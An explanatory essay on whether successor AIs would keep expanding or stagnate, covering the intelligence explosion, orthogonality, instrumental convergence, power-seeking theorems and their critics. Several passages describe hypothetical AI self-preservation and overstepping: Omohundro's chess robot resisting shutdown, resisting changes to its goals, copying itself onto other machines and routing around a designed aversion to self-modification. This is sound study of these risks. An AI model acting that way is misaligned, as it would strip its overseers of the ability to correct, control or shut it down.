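# Would successor artificial intelligences keep expanding, or might they stagnate?

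## What would it mean for a successor AI to keep expanding, or to stagnate?

A successor AI is an artificial agent, or a population of such agents, that directs the future once humans no longer do. It expands if it keeps gaining capability, making copies of itself, or acquiring territory and resources. It stagnates if its growth comes to a lasting halt when physics would still allow more. Which to expect depends on both what such agents could do and what they would want to do. People easily confuse ability with motivation because it is hard to picture a very capable machine that doesn't use its abilities.

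A successor AI might begin as a product that its makers could retrain or switch off. They would later lose that power, perhaps because they died out or because they handed over too much control. The AI would then have power stations, factories and laboratories, and nobody would give it orders. It could design a better version of itself, build a million more copies of the same version, or send probes to other stars. It could also do none of these things and keep a single data centre in good repair for ten million years. Both futures are physically possible, and which one happens depends largely on the AI's goals.

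The sense in which an AI wants anything is open to dispute. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes the working assumption that advanced AI systems would have goals, desires and preferences, and grants that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism. On a modest reading of this assumption, an AI wants something if it chooses actions because they tend to bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings or an inner life.

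### Three kinds of growth

Innovation is growth in capability, replication is growth in the number of copies, and colonisation is growth in territory and resources. An agent can do any one of these without the others. For example, an AI that spends a thousand years improving its own software in one building innovates but does not replicate or colonise.

Replication without innovation is, if anything, easier to picture. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes uploading, a hypothetical technique for transferring a human mind to a computer by scanning the brain in detail and running the result as software. Copying such a mind would take about as long as copying a large program, perhaps minutes or hours, and the copy would be exact. The population could grow explosively for as long as there was hardware to run it on, with no one in it any cleverer than the original. Colonisation can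 also happen without replication or innovation. A single AI could take over one asteroid after another for the metal and sunlight, and run the same machinery on each.

The three kinds of growth can drive one another. Copies need hardware, and hardware needs matter and energy, so a population that keeps doubling will eventually need more room. More copies may also speed up innovation. Chalmers mentions the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 discussed the effects of a rapidly increasing population of artificial AI researchers. But an AI that never built anything smarter than itself could still fill a galaxy with its duplicates, and an observer would hardly call that stagnation. So an argument that an AI would stop innovating doesn't by itself show that it would stop copying itself or taking more territory.

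### Goals and intelligence

The description of the abandoned AI leaves out its goals, which can be final or instrumental. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. If someone saves up for a train ticket to visit her sister, the money and the ticket are instrumental goals, and the visit may be a final goal.

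Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives three final goals that an AI might have but hardly any human does: to count the grains of sand on Boracay (an island in the Philippines), to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely, and to maximise the number of paperclips in the region of space and time it can affect. An evolved creature, even an alien one, would probably care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with one of these simple goals than one with human-like values.

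The examples illustrate what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls the two orthogonal because, like the axes of a graph, one can vary while the other stays fixed. He uses "intelligence" fairly narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. He allows for exceptions at the extremes, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

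One natural objection is that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. Chalmers traces the disagreement to David Hume, who thought a perfectly rational agent could still have arbitrary values, and Immanuel Kant, who thought some values were more rational than others. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, a sufficiently intelligent AI might reject the values its makers gave it. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain. Bostrom avoids much of this dispute by defining intelligence narrowly. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he can still plan as well as anybody, which is all the thesis requires.

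If the thesis is true, nobody can argue from a successor's intelligence that it would surely be curious enough to explore the stars, or that it would surely be content with what it has. Curiosity and contentment would both have to come from something other than intelligence. The thesis also covers only which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. Bostrom does think we can predict something about agents whose final goals are unknown, since many different final goals may supply the same instrumental reasons, such as reasons to survive and to gather resources (he calls this instrumental convergence).

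### The intelligence explosion, and what could block it

The classic argument for runaway growth in machines comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, that an "explosion" would clearly follow, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Later writers quote the version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which Chalmers and Bostrom both date to 1965. There Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

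This establishes, at most, what each machine could do, not what it will do. As Chalmers restates the argument, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines should follow if each machine does what it is capable of.

He also states the argument mathematically. Let G be a measurable capacity, such as programming ability, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can create in another system. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if humans can make a machine that exceeds them in G and if any rise in G from one machine to the next brings at least a proportionate rise in G′. Let δ be the first machine's level of G divided by the human level. That machine can make another whose G is at least δ times its own, so after n generations G can be at least δⁿ times the human level. A hundredfold increase takes log 100 ÷ log δ generations, which is 49 if each machine is ten per cent better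 than its maker.

Chalmers sorts what could go wrong into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. A structural obstacle is a failure of the growth law itself. Humans may already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or may be unable to make anything cleverer than themselves, or returns may diminish, so that a gain of ten per cent is followed by gains of five and then 2.5 per cent. If the gains keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations there are. A correlation obstacle arises when the capacity that grows has little to do with those that matter, as when machines become ever better at programming but no better at solving scientific or social problems. A manifestation obstacle is anything that keeps a system from using its ability to create a more capable one.

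Chalmers calls such a preventing cause a defeater. He assumes that an agent that can do something will do it, given sufficient motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, so a defeater can affect either the circumstances or the motivation. Situational defeaters include wars, technological accidents and energy shortages. Motivational defeaters include disinclination and active prevention, by law or by force. Chalmers is inclined to think manifestation obstacles are the most serious of the three kinds. He judges that the most likely defeaters are motivational, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any.

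Either humanity or the machines might be disinclined to create successors. Chalmers suggests that AIs more intelligent than any human may not want to, either because their designers made them that way or because they are intelligent enough to realise that a successor is not in their interests. The first reason is close to his recommendation that designers give early AIs a strong aversion to creating further systems, so that people have time to study each generation before allowing the next. If the people then disappeared and the aversion stayed, the remaining AI might never create a successor.

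Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that it needs only one AI that greatly values creating greater AIs, even if all the others are reluctant. Chalmers accepts that this may well be correct if the willing AI is the first of its kind. If it comes later, the existing AIs may be able to control it and prevent it from creating greater ones.

This sort of policing may be hard to set up. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers considers AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", a system more intelligent than humans that would monitor and prevent further attempts to build such systems. Chalmers objects that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, so by the time a nanny exists, a more capable ordinary AI can be expected to exist too. This objection has force when human projects are competing, but much less when an AI already runs everything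 and can see a newcomer's hardware being built.

In the same reply, Chalmers says that the success of his arguments, and the prospects for a full explosion, may depend largely on the growth law, which he calls the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. So even innovation depends on more than motive, since a successor AI could badly want to improve but run out of ways to do so.

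### Nothing left to invent, or an early stop

An AI might also stop inventing because it had reached technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has developed nearly every technology that is physically possible. Stopping research then would not in itself make the AI stagnant, since there would be almost nothing left to discover.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, a civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. The way one pours decides where the piles build up first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. He grants that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long the effort lasted, or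 it might be feasible but never attract anyone's attention, even while other research went on.

The conjecture applies only if research continues, so it would not cover an AI that had lost interest in research. As Bostrom points out, having a capability also does not mean using it. An AI could know how to build starships and still stay at home. An AI with nothing left to invent, on the other hand, could go on copying itself and settling new systems for as long as it could reach fresh matter. In a finite world even that expansion would end, because a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually either settle into one of them or repeat itself. Growth that ends long before any such limit is more puzzling.

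Bostrom considers an early stop of this kind for humanity. He divides possible human futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and "posthumanity", meaning a radical change in the human condition, such as a population above a trillion or lifespans above 500 years. On a plateau, technological capability levels off permanently, either near its present level or somewhat above it. After considering the possible causes, he thinks this is relatively unlikely. Physical law does not seem to forbid further development. If the problem can be broken into feasible steps, difficulty would only delay progress. Complexity could cause a plateau only if it blocked all of biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

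That leaves a decision to stop, and Bostrom sees four difficulties with it. Reluctance to continue would have to grow strong enough to overcome the momentum of research. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years or longer. And the means of achieving all this, such as mind control or total surveillance, might change human life so deeply that the outcome would no longer be a plateau.

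These are good objections to a human plateau, and they are a good deal weaker against an artificial one. A single AI in charge of everything has no other country to persuade. It need not die and make way for a generation with different ideas, and its copies can share its goals. Surveillance and control over motives would no longer spoil the scenario, because the human condition would be over already. The difficulty that remains is where the unwillingness would come from. There are several candidates:

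- The AI may achieve its final goals. If it wanted to count the sand on Boracay and wanted nothing else, it might have little reason to do anything after the last grain.
- It may fear its successors, since a more capable machine with different goals could push its maker aside. The law professor Peter Salib has developed this into a full argument.
- It may lack the drives to survive, breed and explore that evolution gave to living things, and have nothing else that does their work.
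- Its goals may freeze at an early date, under such good protection that no new purpose, and so no new reason to grow, ever gets in.

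## Why might almost any goal give an AI reason to grow?

All four candidates face a general argument for growth. Capability, copies and territory are useful for so many purposes that an AI might want them whatever its final goal was. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he used "drives" to mean tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom refined the argument in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence.

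### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicts that such a robot, if it were powerful and carelessly designed, would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also break into other machines and copy itself onto them, and try to acquire space, time, energy and matter. It would rewrite its own software too, because a better algorithm would improve every later game.

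Designers might try to prevent this rewriting by giving the robot a revulsion against changing its own code. Omohundro expects the robot to get around this, perhaps by building a second machine to run the improved program. Chalmers's proposal to give early AIs an aversion to creating further systems must answer this objection. But the workaround helps the robot only if it dislikes a particular act, such as editing its own code, and still wants better chess. If its final goal were that no more capable machine should ever exist, it would gain nothing by having another machine do the work.

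The argument assumes that an advanced AI will behave more or less like the rational agent of economic theory. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. An agent whose preferences fit no utility function can waste resources. For example, someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could drive in circles until the petrol ran out. Omohundro thinks an AI that could inspect its own design would remove such faults before anyone exploited them. Bostrom is less sure that it always would, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever exploiter may lose little by keeping some incoherent beliefs. A successor AI without rivals might be in that position.

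Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file them. An AI might likewise collect asteroids because they help it achieve its goal, without feeling any urge to collect them.

### Bostrom's five goals, and an AI that proves theorems

Bostrom lists five instrumental goals that he expects many intelligent agents to share: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. An AI that wants only to prove as many theorems as possible is a good test of this claim, because mathematics seems to need little from the outside world. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search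 (recounted in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016). That machine could stop once it had a proof, but an AI that wants as many theorems as possible would never finish.

The theorem-prover has a reason to survive, since it can prove nothing after its destruction. Bostrom says this holds only if the final goal extends some way into the future. He adds that software may not care about any particular copy of itself, as long as something with the same goal carries on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that an AI would store its data more than once and spread its copies out, because damage usually strikes one place at a time. Self-preservation therefore supports replication and some colonisation, but it need not support much of either, because the thousandth backup adds less safety than the second.

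Goal preservation follows from similar reasoning. If someone rewrote the prover to care about chess, the world would end up with fewer theorems, so the prover has a reason to resist. Bostrom allows several exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others could trust it, or change its goals because others cared what they were. It might have a final goal of becoming a certain kind of agent, or delete part of its goals if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth. Goal preservation doesn't in itself require growth, and it can favour replication over innovation. An exact copy keeps the same goal, while a redesigned mind might not, which is why Omohundro expects an AI to study itself closely before it changes anything.

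Cognitive enhancement is a form of innovation. A theorem-proving AI would want better ways of searching for proofs, because its whole job is thinking. Bostrom is more guarded about other agents, since intelligence takes time, storage and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need less of its own. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. He argues that enhancement is very valuable when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future. A successor AI that already directs the future has already gained that advantage, so it would keep improving only as far as the improvements still helped with its final goal.

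Better technology, in Bostrom's account, means more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. The prover would want faster chips and cheaper power. Bostrom makes his strongest claim here about a singleton, a single decision-making power with no rival able to challenge it. He expects a superintelligent singleton to perfect the technologies that help it to shape the world, probably including von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair themselves and build copies of themselves from what they find. But he also lists reasons why it might leave a technology undeveloped:

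- It may foresee no use for the technology.
- Development may cost more than the technology is worth to it, especially if it cares little about the distant future.
- One of its final goals may forbid that line of research.
- It may fear that the technology would threaten its internal stability, or make a later break-up more dangerous.
- It may have bound itself earlier not to develop the technology.

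A singleton would also lack one motive that has pushed human research along, since it has nobody to race against.

The most direct reason for colonisation is to gain resources. Much human accumulation is about status, but Bostrom argues that there is no good reason to assume an AI with no society to impress would be content with enough computers to run its own mind, because mature technology could turn almost any matter and energy to almost any purpose. A theorem-proving AI, for example, could use more resources to run faster and for longer, and to set one copy to work on number theory and another on geometry. It would divide its resources between hardware and research on better methods so that an extra unit would yield the same number of additional theorems in either use. This is an example of Omohundro's resource balance principle.

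Computers around a distant star would prove theorems that the home system would never reach. Whether this matters to an AI that wants to prove theorems depends on its exact goal. The delay in sending messages home doesn't matter if theorems count wherever they are proved. But if only theorems known at home count, the most distant colonies are worth nothing to the AI, because the expansion of the universe would eventually stop their signals from arriving.

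Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition assumes that space travel takes few resources and that nobody else has already taken what is within reach. He admits that the reasoning becomes much less clear for an AI that cannot rule out other powerful superintelligences. Without such rivals, he expects a wide range of final goals to lead an AI to settle space in a sphere that grows at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the remaining matter out of reach.

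### A formal version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned part of this argument into a mathematical model, which divides the world into n regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions without allocating anything twice. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. Resources can include machines and techniques as well as energy. The model can also represent space travel by including regions that the agent cannot affect until it has used the resources needed to reach them.

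The agent's utility is the sum

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. It follows whichever feasible plan makes this sum largest. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region.

The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a course of action in one region that yields new resources and eventually replaces any it used to begin with. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but later replace it. According to the first theorem, if a region to which the agent is indifferent offers a cheap lunch, and the agent can take it without using resources required elsewhere for its best plan, then at least one best plan extracts resources from that region. This result is weak because an equally good plan might leave the region alone.

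The second theorem is stronger. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without using anything from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan worth more than u in those other regions, then every best plan extracts resources from region i. A third theorem covers an agent that does care about region i. Let Δuᵢ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. Every best plan still extracts resources from the region if the cheap lunch would supply the resources for a plan worth more than u + Δuᵢ in the other regions.

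Suppose the theorem-prover could prove a million theorems using only the matter of the Solar System, and 1.2 million if it also used the matter around a neighbouring star. If it is indifferent to the star, it will use it to gain the extra 200,000 theorems. It will do the same if it would rather leave the star undisturbed but values that at only 100,000 theorems. If it values that at 300,000, the result no longer applies and it may leave the star alone.

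Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy world in which each region is a row of m cells. Each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions given more weight than others. If one region has no weight and the others start with at least m zeros between them, the agent burns every cell in the unweighted region except perhaps one. If a region does have weight, the agent leaves at most one zero there. In both cases, the agent changes a region that starts full of zeros.

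These theorems are not difficult, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, and anyone who already accepts Omohundro's argument may find them trivial. They are useful mainly because they make the argument's assumptions explicit. They assume that the agent maximises a utility function and always finds the best plan, which amounts to knowing almost everything. They also assume that extra resources never harm the agent, and that regions affect one another only through the resources it moves between them. The model places the agent outside the world, so it can represent the agent's death or growing intelligence only crudely. It treats other agents as predictable parts of the environment.

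In the model, only the final state of the world counts, so the agent loses nothing by waiting for an investment to pay off. Every plan is also finite and ends with a halt in every region, so the theorems address whether an agent would leave useful resources untouched, but they cannot show that it would grow for ever. Whether real AIs would resemble such a maximiser at all is disputed separately.

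The formal argument also leaves open which real-world resources would give an AI more than it used up in acquiring them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss the physicist Frank Tipler's view that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would simply leave humanity alone. They reply that one would have to show that taking nearby resources would use up more than it gained, not just that resources are plentiful elsewhere. The same test applies to distant galaxies, where it is much easier to believe that an AI would use up more than it gained.

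### What it would cost to settle other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated that cost using designs that known physics allows and that later engineers might plausibly build. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to reproduce anything that occurs in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task without human help. The second assumption is easy to grant for a successor AI.

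Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where factories turn half of it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that each load takes five years to process and put in orbit. Because of the feedback, the machines dismantle the whole planet in about 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate satellites around the Sun that captures a large part of its output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

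The swarm powers a set of coilguns, which use electromagnets to accelerate probes along a track. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other things from the rock it lands on. Armstrong and Sandberg put the replicator's mass at 30 grams. They point out that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and contain everything needed to grow an oak tree, which makes more acorns. Nearly all the rest of the probe is a rocket for slowing down at its destination. Some probes will hit dust on the way, so the plan is to send two to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest.

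| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Total energy (joules) | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 1.13 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 1.37 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 5.27 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

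The launch times assume the swarm's whole output goes into the project. Faster probes reach more galaxies because the universe's expansion is carrying distant ones away. On arrival, each replicator would build its own swarm and send slower probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star. The 500-ton figure comes from a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit.

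They think their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are their weakest. The number of probes that must be launched for one to arrive is R = exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of particles large enough to destroy it. For the most distant galaxies at 99 per cent of light speed, R is about 31. If the dust were ten times as dense, the exponent would be ten times as large and R would be around 700 trillion.

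Dust density matters much less for nearer targets. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg said probes could still cross the local supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, if the dust were 36 times as dense as he and Armstrong had assumed. That is more hopeful than their paper, where they warn that a tenfold increase would make it hard to get beyond the few dozen nearest galaxies.

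Travel inside a galaxy may be harder than travel between galaxies. Sandberg said that dust inside a galaxy can be up to a few million times as dense, which would cut the safe range to about 1,000 parsecs (some 3,000 light years). He also said that nobody has measured how common the larger grains are. He thought shielding would solve the problem, but he based this on an informal, unpublished analysis. A probe could also travel slowly or fly above the plane of the galaxy, where there is less dust.

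Rocket efficiency matters because the fuel a rocket needs grows exponentially with the change in speed. According to Sandberg, halving the efficiency squares the ratio of starting mass to payload. With a 30-gram replicator, this might lengthen the launches from six hours to 15 years, a delay he considers practically irrelevant. With a 500-ton replicator and a fusion reactor 45 per cent less efficient than planned, the launches would take a billion years. He suggested that critics look for limits on efficiency or on how small a replicator can be. The 30-gram replicator seems the boldest guess in the scheme, since it would have to mine an asteroid, while an acorn grows in soil and rain. However, the estimate leaves out magnetic sails, which would brake a probe by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas of the target galaxy and might save most of the fuel.

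### Why a weak motive might be enough

If the estimate is roughly right, an AI could care very little about distant galaxies and still go to get them, because six hours of the swarm's output is less than a tenth of one per cent of what it collects in a year. If the theorem-prover valued a theorem proved in another galaxy at a millionth of one proved at home, a galaxy of a hundred billion stars would still be worth as much to it as a hundred thousand home systems.

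Bostrom gives the example of an AI that cares only about what happens in a small region around its home planet. It could use matter from elsewhere to compute better ways of arranging that region and to build stronger defences around it. The benefits would diminish steeply, but the resources needed for each further acquisition would also keep falling, so expansion might never stop being worthwhile. Armstrong and Sandberg add motives that don't depend on having a use for the territory. A civilisation might spread out to survive a nearby supernova, or occupy galaxies only to keep others from doing so.

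These calculations cover the energy and time a colony would require, but an AI might also consider the risks of creating one. A colony in another galaxy would be out of its maker's control for millions of years. If the colony's goals could drift, the prover might be creating a rival with the resources of a whole galaxy, and easier launches would not reduce that danger. A singleton like Bostrom's, which avoids technologies that threaten its stability, could decide against probes for this reason. A smaller risk would be enough to deter an AI that wanted distant matter less.

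## Does the usefulness of power show that an AI would pursue it?

Arguments for growth often slide from the claim that an agent has a reason to do something to the claim that it will do it. Bostrom does this when he predicts that agents will act on the instrumental reasons that many of them would share. Later writers have mostly discussed this step in terms of power, roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Innovation, replication and colonisation can all add to an agent's power. Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour gaining power, and philosophers have argued about how much we could learn from such a proof about what an AI would do.

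### Why most goals favour keeping options open

The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice in reinforcement learning (the training of software by reward). The model has a finite list of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields the most reward possible over time.

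In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a hallway where it can choose room B, C or D. Once the agent enters a room, it can never leave. It is patient enough that only the room it ends up in matters. If each room's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so the right door is the better choice in three cases out of four.

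The argument also works without random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. Six of these put the largest reward in room A, and the other 18 make the right door the better choice.

Turner and colleagues use a more general version of this count. Whenever room A is the best, swapping the rewards of A and B produces a reward function that favours the right door, and different reward functions remain different after the swap. So at least as many arrangements favour the right door as the left. In the theorem, "most" means only that, among all the arrangements of a given set of rewards across the states, those that favour fewer options never outnumber those that favour more.

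The proof works only if the environment has a certain symmetry, meaning that the larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, as B, C and D contain a copy of A if one ignores the labels on the doors. Many environments in which someone can switch the agent off have this structure, because the agent cannot leave the "off" state, while staying on leads to many other states. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost goes to a single "game over" screen, but a living player can still reach thousands of lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

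Swapping two rewards guarantees only that at least half of reward functions lead an agent to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this to at least three quarters in a toy problem and showed that more symmetries can strengthen the tendency. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

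Turner and colleagues also define power mathematically. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each later step compared with the one before. V* is the most reward it can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out reward that the agent did nothing to obtain, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient, room A has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has a power of 3/4, which is the average value of the highest of three draws.

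A more powerful position is not always the better choice. In another of their examples, the agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3, and the less powerful state is the better choice with probability 2/3. The more powerful state leads to every final destination that the other does, plus one more, but going there is a detour for an agent that doesn't want the extra one.

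### What the theorem leaves out

Turner and colleagues don't claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their results assume an agent that always finds the best policy and can always see which state it is in. Trained agents rarely find the best policy, and in most real tasks an agent can't always tell which state it is in. Turner and colleagues still expect their main conclusions to carry over.

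They illustrate the difference with a lottery. Some policy would have you pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They then describe an agent in a world with five end states, two of which it can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. At first the agent acts at random, and its power is the average reward of a single end state. Once it knows how to reach three of them, its power is the average value of the best of three rewards, and eventually of the best of five. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its power rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6. The world hasn't changed, so all the gain comes from learning, which is the closest the theory comes to describing innovation.

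Turner extended the theory from optimal policies to learned ones in a chapter of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He and Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. If so, most settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument. Similarly, he reads a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár as supporting the claim that trained agents would keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but not that they would pursue power.

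The theorem also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The model doesn't cover colonisation, since nothing in it represents distance, energy or other stars. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who give almost full weight to the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Keeping options open can even favour restraint. They give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Under most reward functions, the robot would leave the vase intact for the moment, because breaking it would remove the option of having it whole. An AI that took Mercury apart would likewise lose the option of having the planet whole.

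### What random desires make likely

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from the idea of a random goal and reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Her desires assign a number to every way the world could be, and Gallow supposes these numbers are drawn at random. He asks which acts she is likely to choose. If she has n acts to choose from, he counts an act as favoured when her chance of choosing it is better than 1/n, which is a low bar.

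Almost any act would be favoured by some possible desire. Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. If Sia, the AI in his example, wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources and improving her mind will just delay the milk. He grants that such cases don't refute Bostrom, because Bostrom's claim is about what is likely.

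Gallow does find that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. The bias towards preserving desires is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

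A small calculation shows where the bias against chance comes from. Suppose Sia has three possible acts. Two have certain outcomes, and the third tosses a coin between two other outcomes. If her values for the four outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the coin toss is her best act only about 29 per cent of the time. An act usually needs a high value to be the best, and the average of two random numbers is less likely to be very high than a single number is.

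These two biases could conflict over colonisation, because launching probes could give Sia more choices later but also leave more to chance. When a reader raised a decision in which the biases conflicted, Gallow replied that he had no idea which would be stronger.

One objection is that looking at single choices ignores the main reason to gather resources, which is to be in a better position afterwards. Gallow's finding about later choices partly answers this. But he denies that a bias towards having more choices is the same as a bias towards survival or resources, though an act may sometimes serve both. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Gallow thinks disempowering humans might even close off options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

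A more serious objection is that Gallow draws Sia's goals at random, so her opinion of one world is no guide to her opinion of another, however similar the two are. An actual AI would probably value similar worlds similarly. If it likes a world with a million proven theorems, it will probably like a world with a million and one slightly better, and extra computers would help it however many theorems had already been proven. Goals of this kind make up a tiny part of the space Gallow samples, so his result is little guide to them. Gallow accepts that critics can reasonably object to his distribution, but he wants them to say which one they would use instead. That is a fair request, and to meet it they would need some knowledge of the goals that successor AIs are likely to have.

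### Having a reason and acting on it

Even if extra resources would help with almost any goal, an agent might not pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might well fail.

Some people reply that pursuing power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for Gallow. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the downsides small is already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires. He is right, but the assumption may be mild. If intergalactic probes take as little energy as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, launching them would be a small sacrifice for an AI that wanted the energy for something else. The sacrifice would be large only for an AI with a special objection, such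 as a dislike of disturbing other star systems or a fear of what its colonies might become.

One problem is that "useful" is a broad term. Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what promoting a goal means. If anything that makes success more probable promotes a goal, then even a thousandth backup copy promotes an AI's survival, though the AI might not bother to make it.

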